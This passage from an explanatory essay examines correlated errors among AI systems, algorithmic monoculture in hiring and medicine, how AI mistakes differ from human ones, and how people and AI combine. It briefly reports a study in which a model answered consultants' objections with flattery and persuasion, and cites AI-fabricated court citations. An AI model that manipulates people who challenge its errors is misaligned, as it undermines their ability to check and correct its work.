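Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm traps the firms in this way. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when its rival chose by a less accurate method, since a good candidate is then more likely to remain.

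The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. A nearly perfect one would put the bad candidate last almost every time, and both firms would gain. The loss can also be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The effect also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Hospitals don't compete to diagnose the same patient, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and their problem is the wider spread of outcomes.

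### Different models, similar mistakes

Institutions can reduce repeated errors by buying different AI systems, to the extent that those systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

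Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Today's models are much more accurate than the ones in this study. If the pattern has continued, buyers who choose the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than they expect.

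The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It differs from the correlation c in the variance formula, which depends on how often both fail together. A hospital whose AI misses a finding cares mainly about how often both fail. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who had never met would probably also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time.

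Spiro's study of forecasts comes closer to measuring c. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Errors of people in a crowd typically have correlations of 0.1–0.3, according to an earlier study that Spiro cites. By the variance formula, averaging three models' forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

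However, the 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best possible answer each time. Some of the correlation reflects surprises that nobody could have predicted. The figure for people, 0.1–0.3, comes from different questions, so comparing it with 0.77 is rough at best.

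Spiro also found evidence that the models' biases may have come from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and the models tended to lean the same way on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five topics, but the explanation is plausible because the models learned from human writing. If it is right, human crowds already shared some of these errors, and replacing people with AI would increase the correlation between errors by less than the models' similarity to one another suggests.

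### Rejected everywhere

Correlated errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose a patient in the hospital example asks a second hospital to read the scan. As with double reading, two independent clinicians would both miss the finding only 1% of the time. If both hospitals use the same AI and it repeats its mistakes, the second reading doesn't help and the risk stays at 5%. A patient who can get a second opinion may therefore be safer with clinicians, even though each is less accurate than the AI.

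Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made a similar argument about jobs and loans in a 2022 paper on what they call the algorithmic leviathan. Someone unfairly rejected by one employer can usually try another. If every employer uses the same algorithm, that person may face systemic exclusion, or rejection by every decision-maker in a field. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. Behm eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

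In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure how much different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two hospitals use the same AI and it fails 5% of people, the ratio is 5% divided by 0.25%, or 20. For two clinicians who err independently, the ratio is 1.

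In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often than independent systems would have. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compared only group averages could miss it. Building different systems on the same large general-purpose model sometimes made their failures more alike and sometimes didn't, depending on how developers adapted the model.

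Hiring managers can also exclude the same people, since many share the same prejudices. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant who meets a biased firm therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one. If all the firms bought the same software, it could help the applicant at every firm if it was fair, or hurt them at every firm if it was biased.

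### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion from jobs is largely mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. Someone rejected by the first firm can still be hired by a later one, because higher-ranked people leave the pool as they are hired.

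Using many algorithms doesn't guarantee anyone a job either. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm hires a different first choice. For the same reason, a group of people can all be left out even if no algorithm is strongly biased against them. Hedden and Raghavan find that, depending on the assumptions, a shared algorithm can make the exclusion of a whole group more likely, make it less likely, or make no difference. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90.

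Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed, but many decisions have no such limit. A bank may lend to everyone whose score passes a threshold, and a hospital has no quota of diagnoses. They accept that with a fixed threshold, a person is more likely to get through somewhere if the algorithms differ, but answer that in hiring, this amounts to imagining more jobs. That answer doesn't work for hospitals, because a second hospital that catches a missed finding doesn't take a diagnosis away from anyone else.

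Counting the people who are unemployed at one moment also leaves out how long each of them stays unemployed. If one person is out of work at any given time over ten years, that could be ten people for a year each or the same person for all ten. Most people would think the second outcome worse, though the total unemployment is the same. A shared algorithm that never changed would make the second outcome more likely. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms often change their algorithms, which should reduce this risk, though an update can carry over the old fault.

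In her later work, Creel relies less on who finally gets a job and objects instead that a shared screening tool denies some people any human consideration. She would prefer firms to add some randomness to their selection. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the first screen does little good for a candidate who then doesn't get the job. They compare this to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still began the season with a chance of winning the title.

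### Simulated job markets

Kim and colleagues tested both sides of this dispute with 20 language models, 60 real CVs and 30 real job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% still got no interview. Variety among the models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single model would, but far more than independent decisions would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor matches for the job.

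The second simulation gave each firm one job to fill, so the number of people hired was fixed. This time, applicants who got a job did best when all the firms used the same model, because those at the top of the shared list received many offers and could choose the one they liked most. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used a single model. This matters for people who don't have the time or money to apply widely.

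The firms' results only partly fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. Among the markets that used AI, firms were worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But they did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The quality ratings came from the researchers' own labels for 30 CVs, so the results are a useful illustration and not a measurement of any real job market.

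The two simulations support Creel when the number of places is not fixed, and Hedden and Raghavan when it is. The first applies to an employer that uses AI to decide how many people deserve an interview. The second eventually applies to an employer with one vacancy.

### What counts as independent

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether the models' errors are as correlated as earlier studies found, because some questions are harder than others. Garg also worked on Kim's study, and Raghavan helped start this line of research, so the paper is partly self-criticism.

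Suppose two AI systems read the same 100 scans. Each is right 95% of the time on the 80 easy scans and 20% of the time on the 20 hard ones, which averages to 80% overall. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on about 4% of scans (20% × 20%). Instead, both will be wrong on about 13%, because most of their errors fall on the hard scans. This happens even though, on any given scan, neither system's result makes the other's more or less likely.

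Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data from Kim's study with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to disappear, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can account for any amount of agreement.

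The right definition depends on the decision. A health service planning its emergency beds needs to know how often its systems will fail together for any reason, so it should use the 13%. A regulator asking whether a shared supplier is to blame should adjust for how hard the scans were, since systems from different suppliers would also have struggled with the hard ones. For the human-baseline objection, the most useful comparison is with clinicians reading the same scans, because expecting people's errors to be independent is as unrealistic as expecting people to make none. If clinicians also fail mostly on the hard scans, replacing them with AI may make errors only slightly more correlated.

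### Making shared failures smaller

In the example with 20 emergency beds, one AI system led to an average of 4 deaths. If five suppliers each served 20 hospitals, and their systems failed independently, the average would fall to about 0.5, although the expected number of misses would still be 5. A single failure would fill the beds without overflowing them, and two at once would be rare. The benefit would shrink if the suppliers' systems tended to miss the same cases, and a health service that replaced its best system with four worse ones to get variety might lose more patients than it saved.

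Developers may also be able to train several models that fail together less often, even from one set of data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two sources of shared error. Training usually involves random choices, and if a mistake depends on those choices, a developer can retrain and get a model that doesn't make it. But if the data contain nothing about a certain kind of patient, all the models may fail on that patient however often the developer retrains, and only more data will help. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one person in 1,000. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%.

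Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many different algorithms into one system, which in theory could use all the information in the separate algorithms and do at least as well as they do. This would answer the objection that monoculture loses varied information, which Hedden and Raghavan consider stronger than the objection about exclusion. But they doubt whether rival companies' algorithms could be combined in practice. Everyone would also depend on the combined system, so an outage, or a fault in how it weighed the algorithms, would still affect every user at once.

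A health service can limit that damage by introducing software in stages. If ten of the 100 hospitals start first and the AI misses the finding in all ten patients, the other 90 can keep their clinicians. The wait is short if the hospitals discover the misses within days. If the misses take five years to appear, the other hospitals must either wait that long for a system that is probably better or start using it before they know whether it makes such errors.

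## Errors that people do not expect

A hospital can avoid sharing errors with its neighbours by buying software that nobody else uses, but that won't help if its own staff don't notice the software's mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that institutions have become very good at catching human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, because people slip up when they do one task for too long. Surgical teams mark the limb they are about to operate on, and count their instruments to avoid leaving any inside the patient.

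These safeguards work because human mistakes follow patterns. People make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and at the limits of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models' errors are harder to predict, according to Schneier and Sanders. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. If so, supervisors can't tell which answers to check, and an AI error would be more likely than a human one to reach the patient. That would be a serious problem for premise 3 of the human-baseline objection.

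### Different, unpredictable or more harmful

People who call AI errors strange may mean that an AI makes mistakes on different cases than people do, that its mistakes are harder to predict, or that they do more harm. None of these claims implies the others. Suppose an AI misses findings only on scans from one make of scanner, a weakness clinicians don't share. Staff who know about the fault can predict these errors and read those scans themselves. An unpredictable error can also be harmless if it is so absurd that everyone spots it.

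Schneier and Sanders say that AI mistakes stand out for their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. So anyone who uses their essay against premise 3 still has to show that weird errors do more harm.

### Do people and AI err on the same cases?

Two readers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of cases even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this by measuring how far two decision-makers err on the same cases beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

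Suppose a clinician and an AI both read 1,000 scans that contain the rare finding from the hospital example. The clinician misses 100 and the AI misses 50, and 30 of the scans they miss are the same:

| | AI finds it | AI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician finds it** | 880 | 20 |
| **Clinician misses it** | 70 | 30 |

They are both right or both wrong on 910 scans, or 91%. If their errors were independent, the figure would be (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 86%. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

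κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.36

κ is 0 when the two readers' errors are independent and negative when their errors tend to fall on different scans. It is 1 only when both readers miss exactly the same scans, which can't happen here because the AI misses fewer. Even if the clinician had missed all 50 scans that the AI missed, κ would be only 0.64, so a value below 1 doesn't prove that the AI has weaknesses of its own.

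*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this measure to compare people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard technology for recognising images. In the experiment, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and the popular network ResNet-50. Networks made errors much more like each other's, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system.

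Pictures this odd are good at revealing differences, so the figures are little help in estimating how often a hospital's AI and its clinicians would miss the same scans. Geirhos and colleagues found that on silhouettes, more accurate networks did make errors more like people's.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made the comparison fairer by grading each distortion on how much it lowered people's accuracy. A blurred picture and a grainy one count as equally hard if people do equally badly on them. People matched one another in which pictures they got wrong more closely than almost any model matched them. But when both were wrong about a mildly distorted picture, several models gave the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as another person did. Some pictures seem to mislead people and machines alike. The models were image classifiers and early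 systems that link pictures to text, so the latest models may err differently.

Evidence from language is more mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday puzzles. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both people and models mostly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but people and models often choose "warmer" again. Both are brittle in the ordinary sense. A second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when asked the same question later, and some defended their wrong answers. So people don't always admit ignorance when they make mistakes either.

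A small model matched people's results most closely, getting 61% of the puzzles right while people got 71%. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, scored higher than people, but their pattern of errors was less like people's. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a model that solves a puzzle can't share people's mistakes on it. But it suggests that the systems an institution would most want to buy may also be the ones whose remaining errors look least familiar.

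### Can people predict where an AI will fail?

An AI's errors can follow a pattern that people's errors don't, so Schneier and Sanders go too far when they suggest that AI errors fall at random across all topics. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which people and models formed plurals of invented words, such as "sungus", in four languages. People did worst in English, whereas the models did worst in Catalan. The models' accuracy depended more on the size of a language's community than on the complexity of its grammar, presumably because larger communities produce more text for training. Anyone who knows this can guess that a model needs closer checking in Catalan.

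People's sense of difficulty also gives some indication of where models will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. Models did worse on the questions that human experts rated as harder. But the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, while the experts' confidence was a useful one.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes false confidence partly to training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points more than "I don't know". Testers could remove this incentive by subtracting points for wrong answers.

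Users often have to judge a model from a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how users do this by asking people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and asking again. This produced 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task.

A more capable model can lead to more misplaced trust. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable because it can do everything the first can and more. But users who see it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too, which it will get wrong. They would use the first model only for arithmetic, so they would get fewer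 wrong answers from it.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with the actual results of eight large models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than wrong, and worst if mistakes were so serious that users needed to be 99% sure. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, and GPT-4 still came first at 90%. The models are also old now. I think the study is stronger evidence that people generalise badly from a few answers than that stronger models are more dangerous.

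### Gans's bridge

An average score can also mislead users about an uneven system. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economist's account of the problem, an AI knows the right answers at scattered points and fills in the gaps between them. If a question lies at distance *a* from the nearest known answer on one side and *b* on the other, the expected squared error of the AI's best guess is

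ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known answer and largest halfway across a gap. Halfway across a gap of length 8, the error is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, which is four times the error halfway across a gap of length 2.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the average span is below that limit. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge much safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer spans.

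Test results differ from users' experience in this way only if the tester gives every span equal weight. A hospital that audits a random sample of its own decisions will get the right average, because each kind of span appears in the sample about as often as it does in practice. But a clinician can't tell from the average which kind of span today's patient is on. A clinician who knew that could use the AI on the short spans and ignore it on the long ones, which would make even a rather unreliable AI worth having. Gans shows that users can learn where the AI is reliable through experience, but only slowly if the tasks vary in many ways.

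This argument applies to people too, since doctors also have gaps in their knowledge. But a doctor's colleagues usually know roughly where those gaps are, from the doctor's specialty and years of working together.

### Do odd errors put people off?

If people dislike unpredictable tools, they are likely to avoid an AI that fails at easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, having published their hypotheses in advance. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others.

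Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. It therefore makes sense to bid exactly what the chance seems worth, so a person who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid about $0.25.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids averaged $0.23 among people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams and $0.25 among those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment doesn't rule out a true gap of two or three cents, which is about as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. But people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on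 easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

The errors in this experiment were odd, but their pattern was easy to learn because they all fell at one end of the range of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may care more about whether they can see where a tool fails than about whether it fails as a person would. Their example is a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people readily rely on it. They propose a further experiment with errors that are hard to detect or occur at random, which would test Schneier and Sanders's concern much more closely.

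### How fewer errors can do more harm

A hospital needs to know how much harm gets through, which depends on more than the error rate:

harm per decision = error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × average harm from an uncaught error

Suppose that the hospital's usual checks catch 60% of clinicians' misses, because colleagues know what tired or inexperienced clinicians tend to overlook, but only 10% of the AI's. For every 1,000 patients with the finding:

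| | Misses | Caught in time | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the clinicians but leaves more patients undiagnosed (4.5% compared with 4%). If each uncaught miss does the same harm, the hospital should prefer the clinicians.

The percentages caught are invented, and small changes to them could change the result. If the checks caught just over 20% of the AI's misses, the AI would do better than people. So would an AI that missed 4% of findings instead of 5%, even with only 10% caught. An AI with half the error rate does less harm unless its errors are at least twice as harmful on average, after allowing for the ones that staff catch. A hospital could estimate the real percentages by slipping known mistakes of both kinds into its routine work and counting how many its staff catch, with someone ready to correct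 the rest.

One reason to expect staff to catch fewer AI errors is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Another is that challenging the output may not settle whether it is correct. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model's replies relied on flattery and other persuasion techniques.

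But surprising errors can be easier to catch. If 40 of the AI's 50 misses came with descriptions so absurd that staff caught 90% of them, and staff caught 10% of the other ten, only 13 misses would get through. An error does the most damage when it is hard to foresee and also looks normal once it has happened. Google's "basilar ganglia" was dangerous because it looked like a real term, and it got past more than 50 authors.

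A claim that machines make more severe errors than people needs its own evidence, and a definition can easily assume it. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied a system that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They call an error "human-like" if it confuses two benign lesions or two malignant ones, and "non-human" if it confuses a malignant lesion with a benign one. Non-human errors are clearly worse for the patient, but doctors also mistake cancers for harmless moles, and they acknowledge that people may make some of the errors they call non-human. The labels sort errors by how dangerous they are, so they can't show that machines make more of the dangerous ones than people do.

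### Are AI hallucinations rarer but more surprising?

Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI models probably hallucinate less than people but in more surprising ways, though he added that the answer depends on how one measures it. In terms of this formula, his remark suggests that the first factor is probably lower for AI and that the second may be higher.

Amodei's evidence for the lower rate was fairly thin. Business Today reports that he cited tests, including internal ones on structured quizzes, in which Claude models answered factual questions more accurately than people. A quiz is a weak human baseline for most jobs, because a professional who doesn't know a fact can look it up or decline to answer. Models have improved a good deal since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the lowest rate on one benchmark among models that answer at least 45% of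 its questions correctly. Testing Amodei's claim would require asking people the same questions, with the same freedom to say "I don't know".

The second half of the remark has better support, at least in law. Careless lawyers may misread cases, but very few invent them. Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 American court cases with citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and submitted eight made-up quotations. As with reports of medical AI errors, the count alone doesn't give an error rate.

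These errors got through because readers normally assume that a properly formatted citation refers to a real case. The errors are also easy to prevent, since anyone can look up the case. Both parts of Amodei's remark are therefore plausible, but it leaves open whether the surprising errors do enough extra harm to outweigh their lower frequency.

### Errors that complement one another

Defenders of AI can use the first of the three claims to support their case. If an AI and a clinician miss different scans, a hospital that uses both, and acts when either spots a finding, will miss very little. With the 30 shared misses in the earlier table, the pair would miss 3% of findings. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss only 0.5%. If the clinician missed everything that the AI missed, the pair would miss 5%, and the clinician would catch nothing extra. Anthis and colleagues make the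 same point about knowledge with the example of an AI that can't help its user much in a quiz because it knows and remembers exactly what the user does.

The argument also applies to safeguards, because rotating dealers or watching new staff more closely targets the causes of human error and does nothing about a software fault. A second reading can catch both kinds of error because the reader repeats the task from the beginning. If clinicians share blind spots with one another but not with the AI, a clinician who rereads a scan is more likely to catch the AI's miss than a colleague's. Schneier and Sanders's warning therefore applies most to institutions that check for signs of human weakness or only glance at the AI's answer, and much less to those that can repeat the work.

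### Institutions learn, but models change

Casinos and surgical teams also had to learn which safeguards they needed, so a defender of AI can argue that its errors will become familiar too. In an April 2026 essay, the technology writer Om Malik accepts that people have built their defences, from security audits to reports on what went wrong, around the ways humans are known to fail. But he points out that aviation needed decades of documented accidents to become as safe as it is. Institutions that use AI will learn partly from harm to the people they serve, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it now should count that harm.

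Some of the new safeguards have no human equivalent. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers, which a person would find maddening. This helps with errors that depend on the wording but not with a mistake that the model makes every time. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained one model to flag the skin-lesion system's likely errors and another to pick out the dangerous ones. Together, the two models reduced confusions between malignant and benign lesions by 34.1% and raised overall accuracy from 79.2% to 83.5%.

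Defenders can also reply that the failures critics cite soon disappear. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but they usually supplied positions that break the rules of chess. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the app did its job. The researchers think developers may soon fix this particular fault, and perhaps already have.

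They doubt that the general pattern is changing as fast. To measure it, they divide the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. This ratio would be about 0.32 if the risk of failure stayed the same throughout a task. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task completed half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed near 0.2 and did not move toward the human figure of 0.04. The lower human figure means that people's risk of failing falls much more steeply as they get further into a task, though some of that may be selection, since less skilled people drop out early.

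Rapid change also makes it harder for institutions to learn. If clinicians need a year to learn where an AI is unreliable, and the supplier replaces it every six months, they will always be relying on knowledge of an older version. A hospital can keep a file of the cases that earlier versions got wrong and test each new version on them before using it. That will show whether an old fault has returned, but clinicians will still have to watch for new ones.

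## People working with AI as the real alternative

Clinicians can watch for an AI's new faults only if they still take part in the decision, as they do in most hospitals that use AI. Premise 4 of the human-baseline objection, that without the AI unaided people would decide, leaves out this and other ways of combining people with AI. A hospital could show clinicians the AI's answer as advice, let them read each scan first and use the AI as a second check, or let the AI decide some cases and send the rest to a person. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, used a mixture of these.

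The hospital could also improve how its people work without buying any AI. In the earlier insurance example, a formula with an error of $400 beat underwriters with a bias of $300 and noise of $400. Suppose three underwriters quote separately and the company averages their figures. If their individual deviations are independent, the noise falls to about $231 (400 ÷ √3) and the typical error to about $379. This is better than the formula, though the company pays for three times as much work.

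### Why a team could beat both its members

Suppose a clinician and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 scans:

| Number of scans | Clinician | AI | Clinician who always defers | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | right | right | right | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 12 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **85** | **90** | **90** | **97** |

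The ideal team follows whichever member is right, so it fails only on the 3 scans that the clinician and the AI both get wrong. A clinician who always accepts the AI's answer gets 90 right, which is 5 more than the clinician would get alone, but the AI would get the same 90 with nobody checking it.

The clinician and the AI disagree on 19 scans, and the team's result depends on how the clinician settles them. Deferring to the AI every time would settle 12 correctly, so the clinician has to get at least 13 right for the team to beat the AI alone. Tossing a coin would settle nine or ten correctly and leave the team with 87 or 88 correct scans, between the clinician's total and the AI's. Because the two make different errors, the team can do better than either of them, but only if the clinician can recognise who is right when they disagree.

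### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

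People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The AI usually helped the people who used it, yet an institution that knew which member was better would on average have done best to use that one by itself. (This comparison is slightly hard on the teams. The researchers could pick the better member after seeing the scores, while an institution has to choose beforehand.)

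The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single research project, which used the same design for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
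| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, also can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

The hotel figures also show how premise 4 can exaggerate the case for replacing people. The AI is 18 points more accurate than unaided people, but only 4 points more accurate than people who can see its answers. A company that already gives its staff the AI would therefore gain only 4 points of accuracy by removing the staff.

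The type of task mattered too. Teams scored 0.27 lower than their better member on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options. They scored 0.19 higher on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, but with only 34 comparisons, chance could explain that gain. Diagnosis and bail are decisions, so the loss is the relevant result here. However, in over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about AI as an adviser but provides little evidence about the other arrangements.

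The same researchers have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of their better member, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some entries may be wrong. The overall pattern matches the 2024 one, which is reassuring because the two analyses share almost no studies.

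Doctors can fail to benefit from AI even when it performs much better than they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but a more accurate model wouldn't have helped doctors who didn't use its answers.

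Combining answers by a rule avoids some of this difficulty. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses made by people and AI systems for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI systems made different errors that partly cancelled out. A hospital using this method would have to pay several doctors to diagnose the same patient, so the method suits difficult cases better than routine ones.

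### People and AI on safety questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same opportunity in overseeing AI systems. They had 416 paid online raters answer 3,957 questions, with three raters on each, and took the most common answer as the human one. Some questions were about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others were about deception, bias or plain facts.

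The human answers were right 62.5% of the time, and the answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, were right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. An "oracle" that always picked the right answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%, more than ten points above both.

No real team should expect to reach the oracle's score. If a question has two possible answers, a coin will be right on about half of the AI's mistakes, and an oracle choosing between the AI and the coin would correct every one of those. Shi and colleagues also chose sets of questions on which a model had scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. The gap would be smaller on tasks where the AI rarely fails.

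Errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60). A person's answer therefore added more to one model's answer than the other model's answer did, even though the people were ordinary online workers.

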